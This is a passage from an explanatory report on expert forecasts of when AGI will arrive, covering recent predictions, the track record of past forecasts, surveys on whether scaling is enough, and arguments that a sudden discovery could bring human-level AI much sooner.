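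Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in the November discussion. Erdil puts the chance of runaway progress, in which AI improves itself without needing much more hardware or data, at 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects that by the end of 2027, AI systems will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

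| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
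| Erdil | Runaway progress from AI doing AI research | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

Other sceptics dispute the evidence and mostly don't offer a date. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, set out a case against runaway progress in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), and did not change his mind afterwards. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on tests. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further step costs more than the last.

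### Why these dates are earlier than the surveys'

Definitions explain part of the gap, since a superhuman AI researcher needs far fewer skills than HLMI. But they can't explain all of it. TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI are about equally demanding, yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the institute's median expert said 2050, even on the assumption that AGI arrives this century.

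The survey answers are also older. The institute's panel, the more recent of the two groups, answered half a year before METR's report. But the AI Futures Project was already forecasting the automated coder for around 2028 when the panel answered, so most of the disagreement predates the November news.

Mowshowitz says the recent acceleration is clear only if you count the companies' unreleased models. Access does seem to change minds, since METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and came out with a higher estimate than they had expected. Outsiders can't easily check whether the change was justified, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Access doesn't lead everyone to an early date, either. Erdil works at one of the leading companies, and his median for full automation is close to the survey respondents' date for HLMI.

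Company heads have a financial motive to sound optimistic. Marcus thinks scenarios like *AI 2027* are practically marketing for the companies, whatever their authors intend. The financial motive fits Altman and Amodei much better than it fits Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in a public dispute and wants the companies to pause. It also doesn't explain why Hassabis, who has much the same incentives as Amodei, gives a later date.

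Self-selection probably matters more for the independent forecasters. People who think AGI is a century away rarely start an organisation to forecast it, just as they rarely attend AGI conferences. A forecaster who became known for early dates also has a reputation to defend, although Kokotajlo publicly moved his dates later.

The largest remaining disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. Erdil calls it the main difference between his view and those of Kokotajlo and Christiano. A forecaster who expects ten years of progress in the six months after that point will give early dates for every other capability, including whatever AI is worst at today, while one who expects a modest speed-up can agree about when AI research will be automated and still put AGI in the 2040s.

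### Forecasts that were too early

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him.

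In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a forecast that proved only partly right. He said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better than them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still train radiologists. Software has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and deal with patients. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images.

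Nobody can show that a forecast of AGI was too late until AGI arrives, so past failures don't show that forecasters always predict it too early. If someone said in 1970 that AGI would take two hundred years, that forecast is still open, and would be even if AGI were due next month. The failed forecasts on record would therefore all be ones that were too early, even if forecasters had on average predicted dates that were too late.

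*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is the best-known attempt to study old predictions systematically. They examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is close enough to seem important but far enough away that the person will probably not have to answer for being wrong. They found no support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they are likely to die.

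Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace found in 2016 that the public dataset didn't classify people as experts or non-experts. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had read that way seems to have recorded how each person arrived at their prediction, and they agreed that they had made an error. When AI Impacts compared the groups properly, it found differences, with people who worked specifically on AGI giving earlier dates than other AI researchers. One would expect this from self-selection, but it doesn't show which group is more accurate.

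The finding about 15 to 25 years survived, and AI Impacts' latest HLMI date falls within that range, at 18 years from when the researchers gave it. But in 2016, in the same series of surveys, the wait was 45 years, so the date has not always stayed twenty years off.

### Forecasts that were too late

AI Impacts' 2016 survey asked researchers when a machine would beat the best Go players after practising on only as many games as they had played. The researchers put this more than a decade away. News reports presented the forecast as a spectacular failure because DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a few months before the survey. But AlphaGo had played vastly more games than any person could in a lifetime, so its victory did not meet the condition. Nick Bostrom's forecast is a better example of a prediction about Go that was too late. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he suggested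 that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate, but it took two years.

Better evidence comes from people who gave numbers in advance. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the scores AI would reach by June 2022. Forecasters expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best system scored 50%. On MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 67.5%. AI did slightly worse than forecast at recognising images altered to fool it.

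The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, and several of its questions have since been settled. For one of them, participants estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters put it at 2.3% and AI experts at 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, exactly enough for gold. The superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

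| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' a 1-in-500 chance. But they weren't independent, because language models improved faster after 2022 than almost anyone expected, which pushed up all four scores. So the table is closer to showing one large error than four separate ones, and the superforecasters' error was worse than the experts'. The superforecasters may have learned from it, since by 2026, when the institute asked about software tasks that take people a day, they were giving earlier dates than the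 experts.

Christiano made a related forecast in a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who expected progress to come in more abrupt jumps. In early 2022, Christiano put the probability of AI winning an Olympiad gold by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI did win gold by then, though both had thought it probably wouldn't. Since Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's, somebody who had given their two views equal odds should now favour Yudkowsky's by at least two to one, which still leaves Christiano's with up to a one-in-three chance. Christiano also gave less than 4% to AI solving the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads, and neither company's system solved that problem, the sixth, in 2025. Christiano is now among the people with the earliest dates, but he gave low probabilities here, so he can't be dismissed as someone who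 always expects rapid progress.

Some expert forecasts have continued to underestimate AI progress in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted a best AI score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a collection of very difficult programming-contest problems, but AI has reached 33%.

The sceptics' record is mixed too. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and the next few years brought much larger gains than the title suggested. But he was right that enormous gains on tests would not quickly produce a machine that can do whatever people can.

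*AI 2027* does well or badly depending on the measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario projected for five months from now. Naam finds that the length of real tasks AI can complete has grown much more slowly than the scenario projected. Both could be right if AI is very useful to researchers who break their work into short, checkable pieces.

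### Applying the record to the new dates

Recent forecasts that underestimated AI progress were mostly about tests with clear right answers, while forecasts that overestimated it, like Simon's and Hinton's, were about whole jobs or general intelligence. This is a reason to expect AI to pass the next hard exam sooner than experts predict, but it is much less clear whether or how to adjust a predicted date for AGI.

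There is no good reason to apply the simplest correction, which is to shorten every forecast by the same proportion. In 2022 the tournament's experts expected to wait eight years for an Olympiad gold, and they waited three. If AI Impacts' respondents were wrong by the same factor, the 18 years they gave for HLMI would become less than seven, and HLMI would arrive in 2031. But an Olympiad problem fits on a page and has a proof that someone can check, so developers can have a system attempt huge numbers of similar problems and reward it when it succeeds. Nobody can mark a year of managing a difficult client in the same way. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was already too early, and this correction would have made it worse.

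AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and radiology, which makes the 2027 dates especially hard to judge. Patel argues that it resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has improved quickly, with plenty of easy discoveries available to anyone persistent enough to try everything. If so, the dates forecast for a superhuman AI researcher may well be too late, as those for Olympiad gold were. But some of the work is more like radiology, because a researcher has to decide which question is worth several months of a company's computing power and may not find out for a long time whether it was a good choice.

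## Do experts think present methods are enough, or that a new idea is needed?

Most AI researchers surveyed doubt that present methods are enough. In a survey published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In a smaller survey from October 2026, 52% thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Respondents answered different questions in the two surveys, and both results are weaker evidence than they appear in headlines.

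### The two surveys

The larger survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its president at the time, Francesca Rossi, put together a panel of 24 experienced researchers to report on the state of the field. The society also sent a questionnaire to its wider community, and 475 people answered, about a fifth of them students (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% gave a corporate laboratory, so few can have worked on the largest models.

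76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, although the question covered every current approach. TechSpot says the question was about adding computing power and data to current models.

A respondent could have read "current approaches" either way. The difference became important when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This happened while the panel was working, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Someone who took "current approaches" to mean ever larger chatbots might have answered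 differently if asked about reinforcement learning.

The 76% may also be a share of only some of the 475 respondents, because people chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. People who choose to answer questions about AGI may have stronger views on it than those who skip them.

Cybernews ran the other survey online from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech, its 103 respondents had all published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that no other scientist had reviewed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. The percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

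| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% | 54 |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% | 27 |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% | 20 |
| No answer or another answer | 1.9% | 2 |

If three of the 54 had answered differently, there would have been no majority for a breakthrough. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random from all AI researchers, the true share could easily be from 43% to 62%. The sample is big enough to show that people who are sure a breakthrough is necessary outnumber those who are sure it isn't, but not to show whether they are a majority.

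The answers also aren't entirely consistent. Twenty-three people said that AGI already exists, but only twenty said that current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three people who think AGI exists didn't say that current methods are enough. They may have interpreted "AGI" differently from one question to the next. For superintelligence, which Cybernews defined as AI far better than the best human experts in many fields, the share who think a breakthrough is needed rises to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* (2026).

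The two surveys reached different people and covered different claims, so the drop from 76% to 52% in a year and a half doesn't show that support for a new idea fell. Doubting that scaling is enough is a weaker claim than saying that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. A researcher who expected AGI to come from scaling plus many refinements, none of them fundamental, would have been in AAAI's 76% but not in Cybernews' 52%.

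### Reasoning and original ideas

The list of missing abilities has changed since the AAAI report. In 2025 Rossi, who works for IBM, said in the company's *Beyond big models* that AI still struggled with basic reasoning tasks. Many AAAI respondents thought the solution was symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs apply explicit rules of logic. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system that reasons as well as a person. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that 84% considered neural networks alone insufficient for AGI.

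The essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, claimed that there was not one example of a language model having a correct new idea in any academic field, despite trillions of words of output.

That claim now appears to be out of date. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. It also lists proofs in the theory of computation and many solved problems in combinatorics, some of them by a 16-year-old who ran her own AI system from a laptop. These are extraordinary claims from a trade publication, and some of the other items, such as a candidate theory of quantum gravity, are only proposals. People also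 still have to check that a machine-verified proof proves the statement they care about. But if even one of the results holds up, the essay is wrong on this point.

Advocates of symbolic AI could claim some of the credit for these results. A program that verifies proofs is traditional symbolic AI, and pairing it with a neural network that proposes steps for it to check combines the two approaches. The AAAI panel recommended research on this combination. But proof checkers have existed for decades and what changed recently was the neural network, so the results give little reason to think that reasoning needs a new kind of symbolic method.

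Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the progress came from scaling, because the leading companies publish little about how they train their best models. If one of them had found an important new idea in the past year, other researchers might see only that its next model was better and credit existing methods.

### Learning on the job

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights. Developers normally freeze these weights when they release the model. After that, the model can use new information only if it is in the text it is given, which may include notes from earlier sessions. An employee who handles a complaint badly changes a little as a result, but a model that does so keeps the same weights and can only have the mistake added to its notes.

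Developers could keep adjusting the weights after release, but training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. No published method avoids this well enough for a large model to keep learning from one workplace for months.

The essay *Continual Learning* (2025) calls this ability the missing piece of AGI. It uses the scale of ten human abilities on which GPT-5 scored 57%, and notes that progress on one of them, storing long-term memories, was effectively zero. The essay concludes that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. That seems right if continual learning requires a discovery, since forecasters have no trend to extend when a score hasn't moved.

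Kokotajlo's workaround of frequent retraining, pooled experience and notes should work well for lessons that many workplaces share. If ten thousand copies of a model prepare tax returns, their records contain many examples of each common mistake for the next version to learn from. The workaround works less well for lessons specific to one workplace, such as which of two managers really makes the decisions. Notes can record a fact like that, but reading notes is a poor way to learn a skill such as driving.

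The gap was still open in late 2026, although Patel expects AI to help researchers close it.

### Learning from few examples

People also learn from far less practice than AI does. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives the example of AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay generously assumes that a professional player has practiced 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, a total of 23 years. AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as that.

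The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because AlphaStar started with no knowledge from outside the game, whereas a person who first plays *StarCraft* already knows what a soldier, a wall and a bluff are. Like people, language models start a new task with a lot of knowledge, and they can often pick up a simple pattern from two or three examples in a prompt. A fair comparison would measure how much practice a language model needs to learn a new skill.

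If a model really did need 2,500 times as much experience as a person, it would take 1,250 years to learn a job that a person learns in six months. But 10,000 copies working at the same time could collect that much experience in about six weeks. For jobs that exist in large numbers and give clear feedback, slow learning is mostly a matter of cost. The essay's better examples are skills for which the experience can't be collected at all. Therapists don't record their sessions, and governments don't publish transcripts of secret negotiations. The copies may also have to start collecting experience again when the rules of a job change.

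The essay adds that scaling is running into physical limits, citing a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning as much again as companies already have would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a strong argument against repeating the last few years' growth in computing power, but a much weaker one against the companies' actual plans, because they also make their training more efficient, and scaling may itself speed up learning. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, says in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) that improving the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, makes the later stages faster, because a better model makes fewer mistakes as it tries things out.

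François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills, has been the best-known critic of the view that present methods are enough. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats his remark that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet thought excitement over language models had drawn researchers away from other ideas. But he said this in 2024, before the first reasoning models, so he was not judging the systems of late 2026.

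Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs his own company, did as much as anyone to make scaling the industry's strategy, so he is harder to dismiss as an outsider. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said models generalise far worse than people do, meaning that they cope badly with situations unlike their training. He thought the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research.

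### The physical world

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and used to lead AI research at Meta, thinks language models lack the understanding of the physical world that even young children have. He wants AI to learn "world models", which predict what will happen next and how an action would change it. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds them. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw AI companies' talk of imminent AGI as marketing, and included LeCun among the critics.

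Video is the obvious source for learning about the physical world, but it is harder to learn from than text. A language model chooses the next word, or piece of a word, from a fixed list, so it can give every candidate a probability. There is no such list for the next frame of a video. The frame has millions of pixels, and most of the ways it could vary, such as the exact flutter of every leaf, don't matter. LeCun proposes having the system predict a simplified description of what happens next that leaves out these details.

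*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* treats learning from video as an unsolved problem that no amount of computing power will fix. This is too strong, since models that generate video have learned a good deal about how things move and fall. But they still make mistakes a child would notice, and generating a believable video of someone fixing a tap is very different from fixing a real tap.

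Some researchers think that an AI system would miss something even if it learned perfectly from video. The AAAI panel's chapter on robots argues that acting lets a system test what causes what, whereas watching only teaches it which things tend to occur together. But the chapter concedes that a body is not strictly necessary for this. It sees no obstacle in principle to robots with human-level abilities and suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks. Three-quarters of those who answered the questions on this topic agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, which is a much weaker claim than that AGI requires it.

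How much this gap matters depends on the definition of AGI. HLMI includes physical work, so it can't arrive until robots are good enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition mostly leaves physical work out, so LeCun's objection would apply to it only if office work also depends on knowing how the world behaves. Some office work clearly does, such as an architect's or an accident investigator's.

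### Reliability over long work

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, has pointed out that the best models solve complex mathematical problems but struggle with some very dumb ones. People in the field call such uneven ability "jagged". This unevenness does little harm when a person checks each answer, but in a long task one mistake can spoil everything that follows.

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will succeed at that job 90% of the time, and at a 1,000-step job 37% of the time. So a system that makes a tenth as many mistakes can do jobs ten times as long with the same success rate. Engineers could achieve this with better training and more checking, without any new idea. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes could do better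 still.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are random slips, but Gary Marcus thinks the problem is more fundamental. In a Royal Society lecture in October 2025, summarised by R&D World, he called language models "deeply flawed imitators". If a system fails because it has misunderstood what a client wants, checking each step won't help, because every step may be a correct way of doing the wrong thing. Marcus also argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities, like the old trend towards faster computer chips, and that the scaling trend had already begun to weaken. He is right that such a trend can end at any time. But a year after the lecture, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown.

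Brockman replies to the sceptics that AI's worst performance is improving along with its best. He estimates that OpenAI is 70 to 80% of the way to AGI and expects that within a couple of years AI will be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though still unevenly. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, claims that AGI already exists, but only in the sense that an AI agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He sees no chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia.

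By November 2026, AI systems could carry out long, difficult work in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check much of the result. VentureBeat notes that people still chose the problems, supplied the first strategies and interpreted the results. Naam's figures for real work are also much less impressive than the test results. Of all the gaps, this one seems the most likely to close through ordinary progress, because it has been narrowing for years. Sutskever said in 2023 that if language models turned out to be an economic disappointment, the reason would be their unreliability, though he didn't expect them to disappoint.

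### Needing an idea and being far away

Researchers who doubt present methods may still expect AGI. In a survey reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% of researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, with no date specified, and 24% disagreed.

Respondents who think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough don't necessarily think it is far off. In the Cybernews survey of 103 people, 54 said that AGI needs such a breakthrough, and 68 said that it already exists or will arrive within five years. Those two groups add up to 122, so at least 19 people gave both answers. Unless some of these 19 think that AGI exists and also still needs a breakthrough, they expect researchers to make a fundamental discovery and turn it into AGI by 2031.

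Some of the field's leaders hold similar views. Hassabis has said one or two breakthroughs may still be missing, and he gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Sutskever has doubts about scaling, but he told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away. Someone could also believe that present methods are enough but AGI is distant, because the necessary chips and power stations would take decades to build.

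*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* treats the two claims as one and contradicts itself as a result. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, but also says that nobody has any idea when researchers will work out how to learn from video, and that the knowledge needed for AGI might come soon or might take much longer than a century. Someone who has no idea when a discovery will come can't be more than 99.9% sure it won't come in the next seven years.

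The best defence of such a low number is that researchers must solve several problems in time. If there were five, each with an independent 25% chance of being solved by 2032, the probability of solving them all would be about 1 in 1,000. But the chances are probably not independent. A method that let AI learn from a handful of examples would also help it learn on the job, and perhaps from video. If one discovery solved most of these problems, the probability of solving them all would be much closer to 25% than to 1 in 1,000.

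In May 2025 the New York Times reported that some scientists think the missing idea could arrive tomorrow but would then take years to develop. Scientific American describes a disagreement about flexible reasoning. Some expect it to lead quickly to superhuman AI once it is in place, while others think it will take longer than expected to engineer. A forecaster who thinks an idea is missing therefore has to estimate both how long it will take to find and how long engineers will then need to make it work. AAAI and Cybernews did not ask their respondents about either.

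## What is the case that a sudden discovery could bring it much sooner?

Experts who call AGI distant often mean that they can't see how anyone would build it. If the obstacle is a missing idea, somebody could have that idea next month, and a forecast of decades would have given no warning. Penicillin is the usual model, because Alexander Fleming found it in 1928 by noticing that a stray mould had killed bacteria in one of his dishes, and nobody could have put a date on that the day before. The argument runs like this:

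1. Progress towards AGI depends partly on ideas that nobody has had yet.
2. Nobody can tell in advance when someone will have a particular idea.
3. Experts have called technologies distant or impossible shortly before they arrived.
4. Therefore AGI could arrive soon even if most experts expect it to take decades.

This shows only that AGI could arrive early. To claim that it will probably come sooner than the experts say, we would need evidence that such surprises are common.

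About half of the researchers in the Cybernews survey accept the first premise, that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Rejecting it does little to support a late date, because people who think present methods are enough tend to expect AGI soon.

### Why nobody can date an idea

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument for the second premise in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), as part of his case that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. History depends heavily on what people come to know, and nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow, because then someone would already know it. For example, someone in the Stone Age who predicted the wheel in enough detail would have invented it.

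Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a new idea, but not estimating when someone will have it. A mathematician can give a conjecture a 20% chance of being proved within ten years without knowing how the proof would work. The estimate may be poor, but the mathematician can still make it, whereas no one can describe the proof in advance.

People who know roughly what the idea is can't necessarily predict the date either. The physicist Leo Szilard was the first to work out how a nuclear chain reaction could happen, and in 1939 he helped warn the American government about atomic weapons. He still couldn't have told the government that the first bomb was six years away, as *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

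### Rutherford, Wright and Fermi

People who argue that experts fail to see a technology coming usually cite three stories from physics and aviation. All three are true in outline, but popular versions make the events neater than they were.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times*. By his own account, he was crossing a London street soon afterwards when he realised that an element might release two neutrons for each one it absorbed, so each reaction could set off two more. He applied for a patent the next year without knowing which element would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in late 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team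 in Chicago started the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Physicists were firing particles at atoms and putting in far more energy than they got out, and no refinement of that technique would have produced useful power. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that Rutherford dismissed energy from fission, which nobody had yet discovered. The accurate version supports the argument better, because it shows that an expert can judge every existing method correctly and still be wrong about what is possible. It also shows that, after Szilard's sudden insight, a reactor took nine more years and another discovery.

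Wilbur Wright admitted in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers had just spent a discouraging summer with a glider that produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and learned that a standard figure in their calculations was badly wrong. They flew in December 1903. Yudkowsky's essay correctly gives Wilbur's prediction as fifty years, while the book's website gives it as a thousand, a version found in later retellings.

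The website also quotes a *New York Times* article from October 1903 that put a working flying machine one million to ten million years away. The Wrights flew less than ten weeks later. The newspaper had guessed how long birds took to evolve wings and assumed that engineers would need much longer.

Fermi's mistake, if he made one, was smaller. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked him in early 1939 about a chain reaction in uranium, he called it a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him he put the chance at 10%. Yudkowsky reports this as 90% confidence that it was impossible. The two figures are equivalent, but events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should still happen about one time in ten. Within a couple of months Fermi had helped to measure the extra neutrons. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later said usable nuclear power was fifty years off, but says he has no citation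 for it.

So only Wright clearly gave a date that turned out far too late, and he gave it in a bad mood. Even a long estimate made just before the event isn't necessarily an error. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares making such an estimate to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The average wait is twenty rolls, even immediately before the 1 appears, so a person who expects to wait that long has made no mistake and has had no warning.

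### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky wrote his essay to answer people who wanted to wait for a clear sign of AGI before working on its dangers. He starts with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. A student alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because people don't want to look panicky, so each stays calm and takes the others' calm as a guide. A fire alarm solves this because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm, since people will be able to dispute any sign of it until it exists.

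Several of his reasons are also relevant to the dates experts predict. A technology arrives when the best-informed people can build it, so what an average researcher knows is weak evidence about timing. In 1939, Fermi doubted that a nuclear chain reaction could be achieved. Three months before the Chicago reactor ran, he could see how to do it, but most physicists outside the project could not. Something similar may have happened when METR's researchers saw Anthropic's work from the inside.

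Yudkowsky also thinks that experts judge the distance by how hard their present work feels. Frontier AI research always feels hard, because nobody pays researchers to do what has become easy, but their tools keep improving. He asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go for a graduate student with modern tools to match, in a week, everything the field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. Estimates of how long AGI would take with today's tools will therefore be too long, unless the remaining problems get harder as fast as the tools improve.

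His other complaint is that many confident forecasts aren't based on any model. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said a robot couldn't empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another said AI wouldn't reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that also appear in Metaculus' question about weakly general AI. That second forecast seems to have barely held, since the best systems were still near 70% in early 2019 and reached about 90% that summer.

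The panel's hesitation is good evidence that they didn't know where AI would be in two years, but it doesn't show that they knew nothing about AGI. A forecaster may not know which tests AI will pass next year and still have decent reasons to think that a machine able to do everything is further off, just as a doctor may be unable to predict a patient's temperature tomorrow but can say that a broken leg will take months to heal. One reader who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did objected that, although a secret project could be close to success, seeing no sign of one is still weak evidence that there isn't one.

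Much of the essay has held up. Yudkowsky predicted the kind of dispute that followed METR's report on Anthropic, with some forecasters convinced by the report and others not. But he also wrote that people can rarely predict the timing of such developments more than a year or two ahead, which should lower confidence in a forecast of AGI in 2029 as much as in a forecast of 2060.

### The brain and the waiting computers

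The argument is stronger for AI than for most technologies because people already have a working example of general intelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model trains on. So there is some way to achieve general intelligence with much less energy and data than current AI systems use, though people may not find it.

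*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, makes the most detailed case that a sudden discovery could bring human-level AI much sooner. "Foom" is slang for a very fast jump to superintelligence. Byrnes begins by noting that no AI can think up a company, found it and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He believes language models never will, however much developers add to them. He says he isn't defending this belief in the essay, although much of the rest depends on it.

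People can do such things, and Byrnes thinks the reason is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about a hundred million similar units, and he thinks it uses more or less a single learning method throughout. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. Relatively little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people used the same brain that evolved on the savannah to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered.

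Based on his views about which computations the brain performs, he guesses that with such a method, a single graphics chip made for video games could train and run a system as capable and as fast as a person. Training would take less than a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten more powerful data-centre chips and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

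People in the field call this a hardware overhang, meaning that the computing capacity exists before the method that could make full use of it. Companies have already built enormous data centres for language models. If Byrnes is right, a company with 100,000 data-centre chips could run at least 100,000 human-level workers once the method worked. If his estimate is too high by a factor of a hundred, it could still run a thousand. An AI researcher with the right algorithm could rent the hardware the same day, whereas Szilard had to wait for someone to find the right element and then for an industry to purify enough of it.

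Finally, Byrnes guesses that taking the new method from a curiosity to superintelligence would require up to 30 person-years of research and between zero and two calendar years. By his account, *AI 2027* has the same progress taking millions of person-years. His figure is so low because he thinks a brain-like system would look useless for a long time. Language models get an early boost from copying human writing, but this system would have to work out almost everything for itself. Any obstacle to superintelligence would probably also stop it from learning language or doing useful intellectual work, so by the time it impressed anyone, researchers would already have solved the hardest problems.

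Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned only by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took very little more. His argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself, though he thinks that could shorten the final stage of development.

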